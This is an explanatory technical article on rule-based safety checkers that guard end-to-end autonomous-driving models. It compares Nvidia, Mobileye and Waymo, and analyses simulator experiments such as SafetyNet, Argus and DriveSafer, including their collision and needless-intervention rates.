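Alpamayo is Nvidia's family of open models, datasets and simulation tools. Alpamayo 1.5, a model with about 10 billion parameters, takes in video, text and the car's recent motion, and produces a trajectory with written reasons for it. Se describes it as a teacher model, which developers use to train a smaller model that can run in a car. She also cites Nvidia's disclaimer that Alpamayo is not a full driving stack, lacks redundant safety mechanisms and has not gone through automotive-grade validation.

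Accounts differ on whether the CLA uses Alpamayo. TechSpot reported that the CLA would be the first passenger car with Alpamayo, and NVIDIA states on its product page that Alpamayo runs on the end-to-end stack. Wu says the model that reasons in language will arrive with the next generation of vehicles because the current computer is too limited. These accounts could all be true if the CLA has a small model derived from Alpamayo without the language part.

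The checker tests the trajectory, so it doesn't need the model's reasons for choosing it and probably shouldn't use them. Wu calls the model a black box that will answer questions about what it is doing. Se asks how far such an explanation reflects the actual decision and how far the model produces it afterwards.

Nvidia's term "Halos" is ambiguous. The company announced Halos in March 2025 as a safety system covering all its automotive hardware and software, an "algorithmic safety layer", and a laboratory that inspects partners' products against standards such as ISO 26262 and UN Regulation 157. Se noticed that people at Nvidia also use the name for the classical guardrails alone. So when Nvidia writes that Halos keeps a vehicle within safe limits, "Halos" could mean a chip, an operating system, a test procedure or the arbiter.

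In an interview with S&P Global, Nvidia mentioned tens of thousands of monitors that detect errors or corrupted results, like error correction in computer memory. These monitors help against computing faults, but they would probably not react if a network running as trained proposed a bad turn.

### Whether the Safety Force Field is still in use

When Nvidia announced the Safety Force Field in 2019, it was a main component of DRIVE AV, and developers could later use it as a DriveWorks module. Nvidia's announcement of the CLA software and its DRIVE AV product page do not mention the Safety Force Field, only a classical safety stack, guardrails and Halos.

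The Safety Force Field may still run inside the classical stack under another name, Nvidia may have kept parts of it, or something else may have replaced it. The "no right on red" example shows only that the classical stack now does more than the Safety Force Field did, since the Safety Force Field's designers deliberately left traffic signs to another layer. Without a current technical document from Nvidia, the no-collision proof cannot be assumed to apply to the CLA. Even if the CLA does include the Safety Force Field, the proof would cover the car only if the arbiter never let a trajectory bypass it.

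### Driver assistance now, driverless service later

The CLA's system is Level 2 driver assistance. The car can follow a route through a city, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. The Verge describes Nvidia's system as already in newer Mercedes electric cars, while Nvidia said it expected the American launch at the end of 2026.

At Level 4, a car drives without human supervision within its operational design domain. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz plan a Level 4 S-Class that passengers would book through Uber. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares lists both stacks running in parallel, backup computers, and lidar in addition to cameras and radar.

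This difference limits what the CLA's record can show about the arbiter. If the model proposes something dangerous and the classical stack fails to block it, an attentive driver can still brake. A good record in the CLA would therefore reflect the driver as well as the two stacks, but the S-Class will have to operate without relying on a human.

Nvidia also cites the CLA's safety ratings. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, reports that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, named the car its best performer of 2025 out of 49 models tested. The parts of the rating that involve DRIVE AV cover automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping support and speed assistance. These functions are valuable and the tests were independent, but a car can have excellent emergency braking whatever software plans its route through a junction. The rating does not cover how the arbiter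 chooses between two trajectories.

The inspection company TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems, and Kani reports that Nvidia completed the assessment successfully. He gives no figures for how often the classical stack rejected a good trajectory or passed a bad one.

### Why Mobileye keeps an explicit scene

Mobileye had its formal rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), before learned components took over more of the driving, and it kept the description of the scene that RSS needs. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes the resulting system as a blend of end-to-end learning and separate components for sensing, planning and acting. Mobileye's slides list RSS among the "analytic calculations" that the company does not leave to a neural network.

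Amnon Shashua defended this choice in a 2024 lecture, summarised by Mobileye (2024), by comparing driving with arithmetic. ChatGPT was unreliable at long calculations, so it was given a programming tool that does them exactly. Similarly, there is a formula for a safe following distance, and a network that estimated the distance from examples could only approximate the formula.

His other argument concerns what a network learns by imitation. Many drivers roll through stop signs without quite stopping. A model trained on their recordings may learn the common behaviour instead of the correct one, and more recordings of the same kind would not help. (RSS would not catch a rolling stop at an empty junction either, since there is nobody to keep a distance from. That takes a traffic rule.)

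RSS depends on knowing where the lanes are, because it measures distances along and across them. Suppose the road bends with a radius of 300 metres and another car is 50 metres ahead in the same lane. Measured from a straight line through the ego vehicle, that car is

$$\frac{50^2}{2 \times 300} \approx 4.2 \text{ m}$$

to one side, which is more than the width of a typical lane. If the software wrongly takes the road for straight, it places the car in the next lane. The sideways distance then looks safe, and RSS asks for no following distance at all. An error in the lane lines can thus switch off the rule just as thoroughly as a missed vehicle can.

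The published definitions let a learned planner act freely while distances are safe, but require it to stay within the limits of the proper response once a situation becomes dangerous. Mobileye lists "mathematical safety models" beside a "learned driving policy" in *Driving the physical AI evolution* on its website. The lecture summary does not explain whether the car corrects the learned policy's action, rejects it, or picks another candidate, and Mobileye provides no independent measurement of how often any of these happens.

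### Primary, guardian and fallback

A car with three sensing systems can decide a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, by majority vote. A simpler rule is to brake whenever any one of the systems signals a need to. Mobileye CEO Amnon Shashua objects that this triples the rate of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025).

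Majority voting is poorly suited to lane geometry because three systems may produce three slightly different curves, and averaging a correct curve with a wrong one can produce a curve that follows no lane. Mobileye therefore gives the systems different roles. The primary proposes a lane or a whole trajectory, and the guardian only checks whether that proposal is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the output of the fallback, which is another complete system.

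Mobileye's slides state a theorem: if each system fails with probability at most *ε*, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of order *ε*². The calculation is short. The result is wrong if the primary fails and the guardian approves it, or if the guardian rejects the primary and the fallback fails. Let *α* be the probability that the guardian approves a wrong answer and *β* the probability that it rejects a right one. The combination then fails with a probability of about

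$$\varepsilon(\alpha + \beta + \varepsilon).$$

If all three values equal *ε*, this is 3*ε*², the same as for a majority vote of three. If each system fails once in 10,000 hours, and each hour is one trial, the combination fails about once in 33 million hours.

By the same formula, a guardian that misses 1% of wrong answers raises the rate to about one failure in a million hours. Rejecting 1% of right answers has the same effect, because the car then relies on the fallback alone 1% of the time. Such false rejections are a much bigger problem in a design whose only fallback is an emergency stop, where the same guardian would needlessly halt the car about once every hundred hours.

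Like Weast's calculation for two sensing systems, the theorem holds only if failures are independent, and Mobileye has not shown outsiders the data to support this assumption. In the braking example, the camera serves as the primary, the radar as the guardian and the lidar as the fallback, but all three could still depend on the same map or similar training data.

Mobileye doesn't claim that the scheme covers everything. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and to eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company stating openly which risks it considers reasonable. In Shashua's examples from the 2025 presentation, two tyres going flat at once is a reasonable risk, whereas hitting a baby lying on the road evidently is not. This applies the idea behind RSS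 again, with further judgements about what is reasonable.

### Waymo's check on its own driver

Waymo described its architecture in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One part of its model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For instance, it can prompt the car to take another route when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. A component called the World Decoder uses both parts to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories.

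Engineers can train the parts of Waymo's model together, as in an end-to-end model, and the parts exchange learned numerical descriptions that people can't read. But the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the elements of the road in readable form. Waymo says it does this partly so that the car's decisions can be checked during the drive. A separate on-board validation layer then verifies the trajectories.

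Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer both independent and "AI-based", and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques.

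This differs greatly from Simplex, in which the checker has authority because it is simple enough to verify. Checking whether a trajectory exceeds an acceleration limit doesn't require reinforcement learning. The learned parts may predict where other road users will go or interpret which traffic law applies, and both are difficult problems. But a hard limit applied to a learned prediction is only as dependable as the prediction.

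Neither post gives the constraints, the assumed braking rates or the rejection rate, and neither explains what the car does after a rejection. The posts show that a check exists and roughly where it sits, but no one outside Waymo can tell from them whether it would satisfy any of the formal definitions discussed so far. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) wrote that Waymo had revealed "a little more of its secret sauce", and connected the timing with recent incidents in which Waymo's cars had killed pets.

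Waymo's crash record is much better than human drivers', but it reflects the whole car, including the lidar, the maps and the learned model's cautious driving, so it cannot show how many crashes the validation layer prevented. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had found pure end-to-end systems unable to meet its safety requirements at its scale. He may be right, and Waymo is better placed to know than almost anyone. However, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives no numbers for that finding and notes that stricter standards would favour the company with the longest record.

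### What each checker has to go on

All three companies keep some readable description of the scene, so none of them applies rules directly to the internal state of a neural network. They differ in where the description comes from.

| | Nvidia (CLA) | Mobileye | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main proposal | End-to-end model | Primary system | Learned driving model |
| Check | Classical stack | Guardian, with RSS for distances | AI-based validation layer |
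| Scene description | Classical stack's own perception | Explicit lanes and objects | Objects and road elements, at least partly from the driving model |
| After a rejection | Details unpublished | Fallback's answer | Details unpublished |
| Possible shared causes of failure | Cameras, radars, chip | Maps, training data | Sensor processing, foundation model |

Nvidia's classical stack has its own perception software, so it can still detect a pedestrian that the end-to-end model overlooks and reject the trajectory. But the two stacks in the CLA share their sensors, which consist of 10 cameras, 5 radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors according to a summary of Nvidia's demonstration video, *Navigating San Francisco*. RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on a single Orin chip. Low sun that blinds the front camera affects both stacks at once, and only the radar may still detect anything. The planned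 S-Class would reduce this dependence on shared hardware by adding lidar and duplicate computers. Wu says Level 4 requires lidar, although he concedes that someone might prove otherwise by driving enough miles.

Mobileye has the clearest plan for limiting shared failures, at least in theory. In its error formula, the guardian's independence from the other two systems matters as much as the quality of any one system.

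Waymo's arrangement has a less obvious weakness. According to Waymo's 2025 description, the World Decoder generates both the car's trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation", so the validation layer gets at least some of its input from the component it checks. If the first stage of the model fails to detect a cyclist, the trajectory, the object list and the validation signals may all fail to account for the cyclist. Waymo could use its lidar to run a separate, non-learned obstacle detector like the one Bansal and colleagues build on, but neither post mentions one.

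### Whether the checker holds the driver back

Letting a simple checker overrule a good learned model may limit how well the car drives. The model has access to the full sensor data and can use clues that no object list contains, such as a pedestrian's posture. If the checker works from a less detailed description, the car can act only on what that description includes whenever the two disagree. Developers could then keep improving the model while the car hardly improved, because the classical stack had become the bottleneck.

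Waymo mentions police officers' hand signals as a case that its Gemini-trained model should handle. If an officer waves a car through a red light, a checker that recognises the light but not the gesture would stop the car. The better the model is at interpreting gestures, the more often the checker would override a correct decision.

The objection gets stronger as models improve. Suppose a model proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the checker rejects a harmless trajectory once in 100. The car then suffers ten needless interventions for each useful one. If developers make the model a hundred times safer and leave the checker alone, the ratio becomes a thousand to one. That may still be a bargain if a needless intervention means a second of gentle braking. But if one in a thousand of them gets the car hit from behind, the checker causes about as many crashes as it prevents.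 (These rates are invented, and the companies' accounts do not supply the real ones.)

On Se's test ride, the car was sometimes too cautious, hesitating, yielding too readily to other drivers, and braking for no reason. She links this to the modest computer and the lack of lidar. A passenger cannot tell whether the learned model or the classical stack was responsible.

Speed is another possible bottleneck. Wu says that a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds from sensor input to trajectory, while Nvidia's model needs less than 100. With the RSS values used earlier (two cars at 25 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the lead car), and counting only computing time, a response time of 0.1 seconds gives a safe gap of 43 metres, and 0.3 seconds gives 52. The checker's delay matters only when the model does not react, because if the model notices the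 danger first and brakes, the checker has nothing to correct. A guarantee meant to hold whatever the model does therefore has to use the checker's longer response time.

The usual reply is that a checker does not need to drive well. It only needs to detect whether something solid is in the way and how fast the gap is closing, so it can ignore posture, gestures and most of what makes driving difficult. Such a checker would not identify the significance of the burning vehicle, but it would not stop the model from acting on it either. A narrow checker rarely intervenes, so little of the model's better understanding is wasted.

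This reply is largely convincing for low speeds. At 8 m/s, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², a car stops in about 6 metres, and an obstacle at that range is fairly easy to detect. At 30 m/s the same car needs about 65 metres, so a collision with a stationary object that far away already counts as "imminent", and the checker needs good long-range perception after all.

A narrow checker also intervenes late. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. If the car was still travelling at 44 miles per hour (71 km/h), braking at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds would have slowed it to about 38 km/h. That could have greatly improved the victim's chances, but it would not have prevented the crash. Keeping a safe distance beforehand, as RSS requires, prevents situations in which a last-moment check can only make a crash less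 severe.

The reply also does not cover the checkers that Nvidia and Waymo describe, which they say enforce traffic rules. Such a checker has to read signs and lights and handle exceptions, so the officer at the junction is a problem again. The Safety Force Field's original separation of collision checks from traffic rules therefore looks sensible, because a collision check can remain narrow and its result can be final, while a traffic-rule check needs some way to accept a legitimate exception.

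### The developers who rely on learning

Alex Kendall, founder of the British company Wayve, instead aims to replace the hand-engineered driving stack with end-to-end deep learning, according to Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview with him, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. The main attraction is that Wayve's system is supposed to adapt to new vehicles and cities within weeks. Hand-written components tend to need rework in a new country because signs, road markings and local habits differ.

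In that summary, Kendall's argument is about how to build the driver. It is not by itself an argument against safety envelopes, because a company could accept all of it and still put a small collision check between the model and the brakes. It counts against a full classical stack like Nvidia's, because engineers have to bring that stack to every new city along with the model.

Axios groups Tesla and the Canadian-founded company Waabi with Wayve, and Hawkins writes that Tesla relies exclusively on end-to-end networks. This is a journalist's description rather than a technical statement by Tesla, and it does not establish that the cars have no other checks. Hawkins reports that Tesla's Full Self-Driving system has covered more than 8.5 billion miles and has been implicated in incidents with 23 injuries and at least two deaths. These figures cannot show whether end-to-end networks are safe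 on their own, because Full Self-Driving on customers' cars is mostly a supervised system, and the driver does the checking that Nvidia also assigns to its classical stack.

An Nvidia executive told Hawkins that the company had tested its system against Tesla's on the road and found that drivers took over about as often in each, with sometimes one ahead and sometimes the other. No outsider has checked the result. If it is right, it suggests that the classical stack neither made the ride much worse nor made takeovers noticeably rarer. But drivers mostly take over because of everyday awkward driving, while a guard is meant for rare emergencies, and the two cars also had different models and sensors.

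Other developers are moving towards designs that combine rules with learned models. GM's *Compound AI* describes adding constraints, basic physics and the rules of the road to an end-to-end system, because the inner workings of a purely end-to-end one are hard to interpret and validate. Wu hopes that a model will one day learn to drive from a rule book and 20 hours of practice, which is close to what Wayve wants, but he still calls the classical stack the foundation of Nvidia's driverless design.

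## Experiments with rule-based guards on end-to-end models

Unlike Nvidia and Waymo, the developers of several experimental guards have published how many crashes their rules prevent, though nearly all the figures come from simulators. In these experiments, the guards usually prevent many collisions but make the car slower and more hesitant.

### SafetyNet on the streets of San Francisco

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), an early example from Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet, used a neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving to propose trajectories. The network took a list of detected objects and a detailed map as input, so it was a learned planner inside a modular system rather than an end-to-end model.

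A fallback layer checked whether the car could physically follow each trajectory the network proposed, whether the trajectory broke a traffic rule, and whether it came too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If a trajectory failed any check, the layer generated alternatives that followed the lane, some of which ended in an emergency stop. The car then drove the acceptable alternative closest to the original.

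| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the recorded human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback layer cut collisions by 95%, where a collision includes coming within 5 centimetres of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road. It also made the ride smoother, so most of the uncomfortable braking must have come from the network. With the layer on, even networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving had few collisions, although they drove much worse without it. The collision rate therefore seems to have depended more on the rules than on the quality of the network.

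Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time. They take this as evidence that the layer is needed, but they do not report how often the network's own plan would have been safe. The distance was also too short to test the collision rate. At 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would drive 150 miles without a collision about half the time.

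The rules did not prevent every failure. In one simulated case, the network had steered close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The rule layer had no rule about distance from the lane boundary, and its fallback left too little room between the two vehicles.

### How the benchmarks score a drive

Most of the later experiments use CARLA, the simulator in which Suk and colleagues tested their version of the Safety Force Field. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short CARLA routes covering 44 kinds of situation. Its success rate is the share of routes that a car completes in time and without violations. Its driving score multiplies the completed share of each route by a penalty for every infraction, then averages across routes. The maximum score is 100.

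Models are often tested on the same kinds of scene they were trained on, so a high score may reflect memorization. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) therefore built 100 pairs of routes for *Fail2Drive*. The routes in each pair have the same road, traffic and task, but one contains familiar objects and the other contains something new, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. On average, the success rates of seven learned models were 22.8% lower on the routes with something new.

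The four strongest models all failed when a wall blocked the road. In most cases, the wall had a picture of a road on it. One of these models, TransFuser++, has lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is painted on it. On another blocked road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to continue at full speed. A rule can catch that kind of mistake because the car has already detected the obstacle.

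### Five rules on the pedals and steering

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues tested this idea on TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a newer model from the same family that uses cameras, lidar and radar. They left the trained network unchanged and placed a guard between its final commands and the car. "Neuro-symbolic" means that a neural network describes the scene and explicit rules operate on that description.

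The guard puts throttle and brake on one scale, from 1 (full throttle) to −1 (full braking). Four rules set an upper limit on this number, and the fifth limits steering:

- **Collision:** blocks the throttle when something solid is on the planned path, unless it is clearly pulling away, and brakes if the gap becomes unsafe.
- **Speed:** reduces the throttle near the urban speed limit and brakes mildly above it.
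- **Red light:** brings the car to a stop if it can no longer safely continue through the junction.
- **Pedestrian:** slows the car early when someone is in its path or about to enter it.
- **Steering:** allows smaller steering angles at higher speeds, so that the tyres keep their grip.

The red-light rule shows how a distance becomes a pedal limit. If the stop line is *d* metres away and the car can brake at *b*, the highest speed from which it can still stop is $\sqrt{2bd}$. The guard subtracts the car's current speed *v* and divides by a constant $v_c$ to get the limit

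$$u_{\max} = \frac{\sqrt{2bd} - v}{v_c},$$

which it cuts off at 1 and −1. The table uses illustrative values: a speed of 12 m/s, braking of 4 m/s² and a constant of 5 m/s.

| Distance to stop line | Highest speed from which the car can stop | Limit on throttle and brake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 15.5 m/s | 0.70 |
| 20 m | 12.6 m/s | 0.13 |
| 12 m | 9.8 m/s | −0.44 |
| 6 m | 6.9 m/s | −1 (full braking) |

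If the network's command is 0.5, the guard leaves it unchanged at 30 metres, reduces it to 0.13 at 20 metres and replaces it with braking at 12 metres. At exactly the highest safe speed, the limit is zero, which means the car coasts. The rule brakes only when the car is slightly above that speed, so the designers' safety margin before the stop line has to cover the extra stopping distance. When the network's classification of the light's colour is uncertain, the guard weakens the restriction.

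The largest permitted steering angle shrinks with the square of the speed. A car with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres and a sideways acceleration limit of 4 m/s² could turn its front wheels by up to 6.6 degrees at 10 m/s, but only 1.7 degrees at 20 m/s.

The collision rule uses a shortened form of the RSS distance formula. It leaves out acceleration during the response time and the second distance that Koopman and colleagues added for a car that brakes harder than the one ahead. Whether the second omission matters depends on the assumed braking rates, which the paper does not list. The rule applies only to objects in a corridor around the network's planned path, so that the car does not brake for parked cars at the kerb. The corridor narrows when the path bends around an obstacle.

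The guard is a correction in the sense used earlier, since it picks the acceptable command nearest to the original. Each rule limits either the pedals or the steering, so the guard only cuts the pedal and steering commands back to their separate limits. It therefore cannot replace braking with a swerve, which the Safety Force Field can do.

### The 15% rise in task success

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded model three times on each of Fail2Drive's routes.

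| | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TFv6 alone | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Success rate, with guard | 92.3% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, TFv6 alone | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| Driving score, with guard | 86.7 | 80.0 |

The reported 15% is a relative increase. The success rate on the unfamiliar routes rose by 10.6 percentage points, or from 212 to 244 successes in 300 runs. Those runs cover the same 100 routes three times, so they are weaker evidence than 300 different situations would be. The figures for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard, whereas the researchers ran the guarded version themselves, so differences in how the two groups ran the simulator may account for part of the change.

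The share of runs with a collision fell in every category: from 15.0% to 7.7% for fixed objects, from 6.3% to 3.0% for pedestrians, and from 4.7% to 3.3% for vehicles. The paper's claim of "up to 53%" fewer collisions refers to pedestrians. The percentages probably describe the 300 unfamiliar runs, in which case the number of runs with a pedestrian collision fell from 19 to 9.

The driving score hardly changed because the guard replaced collisions with delays. The share of runs in which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. For example, when the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car, which then stayed there until time ran out. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. That is reasonable, though a car stopped in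 a live traffic lane can also cause a crash.

The guard used the network's own object detections, map of the scene and planned path, along with radar readings, and had no access to the simulator's ground truth. Radar can reveal a solid object that the network does not recognise, which is how the guard stopped the car in front of a painted wall. But if the network overlooks a pedestrian and the radar return is weak, the guard has no detection to act on.

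The paper does not count needless interventions directly. The results on familiar routes give a rough idea of how much they hurt performance, since TFv6 already drives well there and the guard can only slow it down. On Bench2Drive, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so about five times as many routes failed. Whether this drop is small depends on how often a car meets unfamiliar situations, which are far rarer than familiar ones in ordinary traffic.

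The researchers also did not switch off the rules one at a time, so each rule's effect is unclear. The collision rule may have prevented nearly all the crashes while the speed rule caused most of the delays, or the other way round.

### How Argus takes over and hands back control

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the rules more authority in *ARGUS*. When their system detects danger, it takes over the driving until the danger has passed. They tested it on three end-to-end models, TCP, UniAD and VAD.

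A monitor projects the paths of the ego vehicle and its neighbours three seconds ahead, holding vehicles to their current steering and acceleration and pedestrians to their current speed and direction. To allow for errors, it enlarges the outlines of road users, up to double size for other vehicles. It then checks for a predicted collision that is not receding, a stop sign or red light that the car is about to run, or a car standing still without a valid reason.

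Argus takes control from the model when nearly all of the last five checks show a collision or signal violation, or when the car has been stuck throughout a separate time window. It does not take over after a single warning, because the prediction may be wrong. While Argus drives, the model keeps proposing trajectories and the monitor keeps checking them. The model gets control back after 20 clean checks in a row.

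During a takeover, a search algorithm finds a way around stationary obstacles, and a standard car-following formula sets the speed. Argus treats each road user it might hit, and each stop line, as a vehicle ahead. It calculates a speed for each and uses the lowest. Unlike the guard on TFv6, Argus can therefore get a stuck car moving again.

Wang and colleagues tested Argus with a scene description that a neural network built from camera images, and again with ground truth from the simulator. These are the results on Bench2Drive:

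| | TCP | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, model alone | 14.6% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Success rate, Argus with cameras | 32.7% | 39.6% | 39.1% |
| Success rate, Argus with ground truth | 38.6% | 52.3% | 44.6% |
| Collisions per km, model alone | 8.2 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Collisions per km, Argus with cameras | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Collisions per km, Argus with ground truth | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

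The paper's headline 150% improvement in driving score is the average of a 54% improvement on Bench2Drive and a 247% improvement on 20 much longer routes. The 54% is a better measure of what Argus achieved, because the models could barely drive on the longer routes. UniAD's score there, for example, rose from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100, and no model completed any of them with or without Argus.

Even that gain may come partly from replacing a poor driver with a better one. Without the guard, all three models failed more than 80% of the Bench2Drive routes, and Wang and colleagues do not report how well the rule-based driver would have done on its own.

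Argus's developers argue that, given accurate perception and an accurate model of vehicle motion, it guarantees that the car will not run into a vehicle ahead. With ground-truth data, the cars still had about four collisions per kilometre. In some of these, other vehicles may have driven into the cars. Another possible reason is that the monitor predicts only one future for each road user, while the Munich group's reachable sets cover every legal future. The car-following formula also assumes comfortable braking of 20 m/s², about twice the hardest braking an ordinary car can achieve.

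Delay is another obstacle to using Argus on a road. The camera-based monitor took about 365 milliseconds per frame. Unless the computations overlap, five checks would take 1.8 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres in that time.

### Needless takeovers

Among these guards, researchers directly measured needless interventions only for Argus. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation. With camera perception, 36% of takeovers were needless. A takeover preceded 94% of violations. With ground truth, the needless share fell only to 31%, so most needless takeovers seem to result from the predictions and rules rather than from faulty perception.

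As in the earlier example with invented rates, a larger share of takeovers would be needless with a better model. For every 100 violations, Argus anticipates 94 and takes over needlessly about 53 times, so about 36% of its takeovers are needless. If the model made a tenth as many dangerous mistakes and the number of false alarms stayed the same, that share would be 85%. Tests on weak models therefore overstate how precise a guard would be on a good one.

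Wang and colleagues tested Argus with UniAD on ten routes, varying the number of warnings required for a takeover. When one warning was enough, Argus caught every violation, but 70% of its takeovers were needless. When eight warnings out of ten were required, 40% were needless and it missed half the violations. With the chosen setting, it caught every violation and 33% of its takeovers were needless. With only ten routes, these percentages are based on very few events.

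They also removed parts of the rule-based driver on the same ten routes. With VAD, the success rate was 20% with neither the search for a way around obstacles nor the extra "vehicles ahead". Adding only the search left it at 20%, adding only the extra vehicles raised it to 50%, and adding both raised it to 60%. This suggests that choosing what to slow down for matters most. They did not remove the collision, signal or stalling rule, so the contribution of each is unknown.

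### Interventions that cause a crash

A guard that steers the car can cause a new collision while preventing another. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) combines TransFuser++ with a rule-based planner that takes over when the risk along the network's path exceeds a threshold. The rules cover traffic law as well as collisions. For example, the car must give way to an ambulance even on a green light.

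In 160 simulated encounters with a vehicle running a red light, TransFuser++ hit the other vehicle 48 times without the rules and 5 times with them. But in seven runs, the rule-based planner steered away from the other vehicle more sharply than the car could follow, and the car hit a tree or fence. Including these crashes, collisions fell from 48 to 12, a reduction of 75% rather than the reported 89%. TFv6, a newer model, had eight collisions in the same encounters without any rules, slightly fewer than TransFuser++ had with them.

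These results also relied on ground truth from the simulator for the objects' speeds and lanes and for identifying emergency vehicles, although the network detected the objects itself. The system ran slower than real time.

### DriveSafer and safety in training

In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) relied on training for much of the model's safety. They started with DiffusionDrive, which generates several possible trajectories by removing noise from rough initial versions, and added training penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily.

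While the trained model is driving, DriveSafer varies the model's top-ranked trajectory by changing the heading or speed by 5% or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the model's second- and third-ranked trajectories, scores all the candidates using a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and selects the safest. The method assumes that the car's estimated position is accurate to within a fraction of a lane.

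Sural and Rajkumar tested a rule-based guard on *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from recorded real traffic. The model receives real sensor data and outputs a single four-second trajectory. A scene scores zero if, for example, the car leaves the road or causes a collision with a moving road user. With the guard, these "catastrophic failures" fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146 scenes, a 48% reduction.

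Nearly all of that improvement came from staying on the road. Catastrophic failures from leaving the road fell from 448 to 154, while the others fell only from 205 to 186. The benchmark's collision score barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. DriveSafer therefore seems to have made much better use of the map but hardly improved at avoiding other road users. The paper reports no separate tests of the training penalties and the selection step, so it is unclear which of them helped.

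The guards on TFv6 and Argus intervene at a fixed limit or threshold. DriveSafer picks the best-scoring candidate, and Sural and Rajkumar describe no separate emergency manoeuvre for when every candidate is bad. In the 340 remaining failures, the car would have driven the chosen trajectory anyway.

Learned safety scores can result in fewer collisions. In *SafeDrive*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the chance of hitting each nearby road user at each moment of a candidate trajectory. Their model had 61 collisions in the same 12,146 scenes. However, a network that underestimates the risk from an unusual vehicle can still give a dangerous trajectory the highest score.

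### Why an average does not limit a single action

NAVSIM averages its scores over all scenes, so small gains in progress and comfort across many scenes can outweigh a few crashes. For example, a planner that scores 95 in 98 scenes and 0 in two scenes where it causes a crash averages 93.1, while a planner that scores 88 in all 100 scenes averages 88. The average also doesn't show what a planner would do in the next scene.

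Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe2Drive*, demonstrated this with 100 CARLA routes containing roadworks, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians. TFv6, which scores 94.7 on Bench2Drive, scored 40.0 on these routes and had a collision on 43 of them. (They give its Bench2Drive success rate as 82.1%, compared with 99.0% in the paper on the guard, so the two papers may count success differently.)

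In one scene, a child ran across the road on a stormy night. The child was visible to TFv6's cameras for 1.2 seconds before the impact. The car braked, accelerated again and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. A pedestrian rule on the pedals would have prevented the car from accelerating again, provided the network had detected the child. The rule applies to that command even if no benchmark contains a similar scene.

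A training penalty cannot provide this, no matter how much it raises the average. However, the experiments do not prove that the guards' limits are right.

### Rare events and the driver behind

A benchmark success rate cannot be converted into a crash rate per mile on real roads, because benchmark designers choose difficult situations without matching how often each occurs in traffic. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not transfer directly to real driving.

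The tests also cover little driving compared with how rare serious accidents are. NAVSIM's 12,146 four-second scenes add up to 13.5 hours. A planner that passed all of them could still fail in as many as one in about 4,000 scenes, at 95% confidence. Even if the scenes were typical of ordinary traffic, that would be one failure per 4.5 hours of driving, compared with the RSS designers' figure of one fatal accident per million hours for human drivers.

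These tests also show little about the rear-end collisions that needless braking can cause, a risk that the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. In NAVSIM, other road users do not react to the car, and the benchmark does not count certain collisions that are not the car's fault, such as those that happen while it is standing still. Progress counts for 5 of the 12 points in its weighted average and comfort for 2. A car that stopped for no reason and made no progress could still get the other 5 points, or 42%, even if it braked violently.

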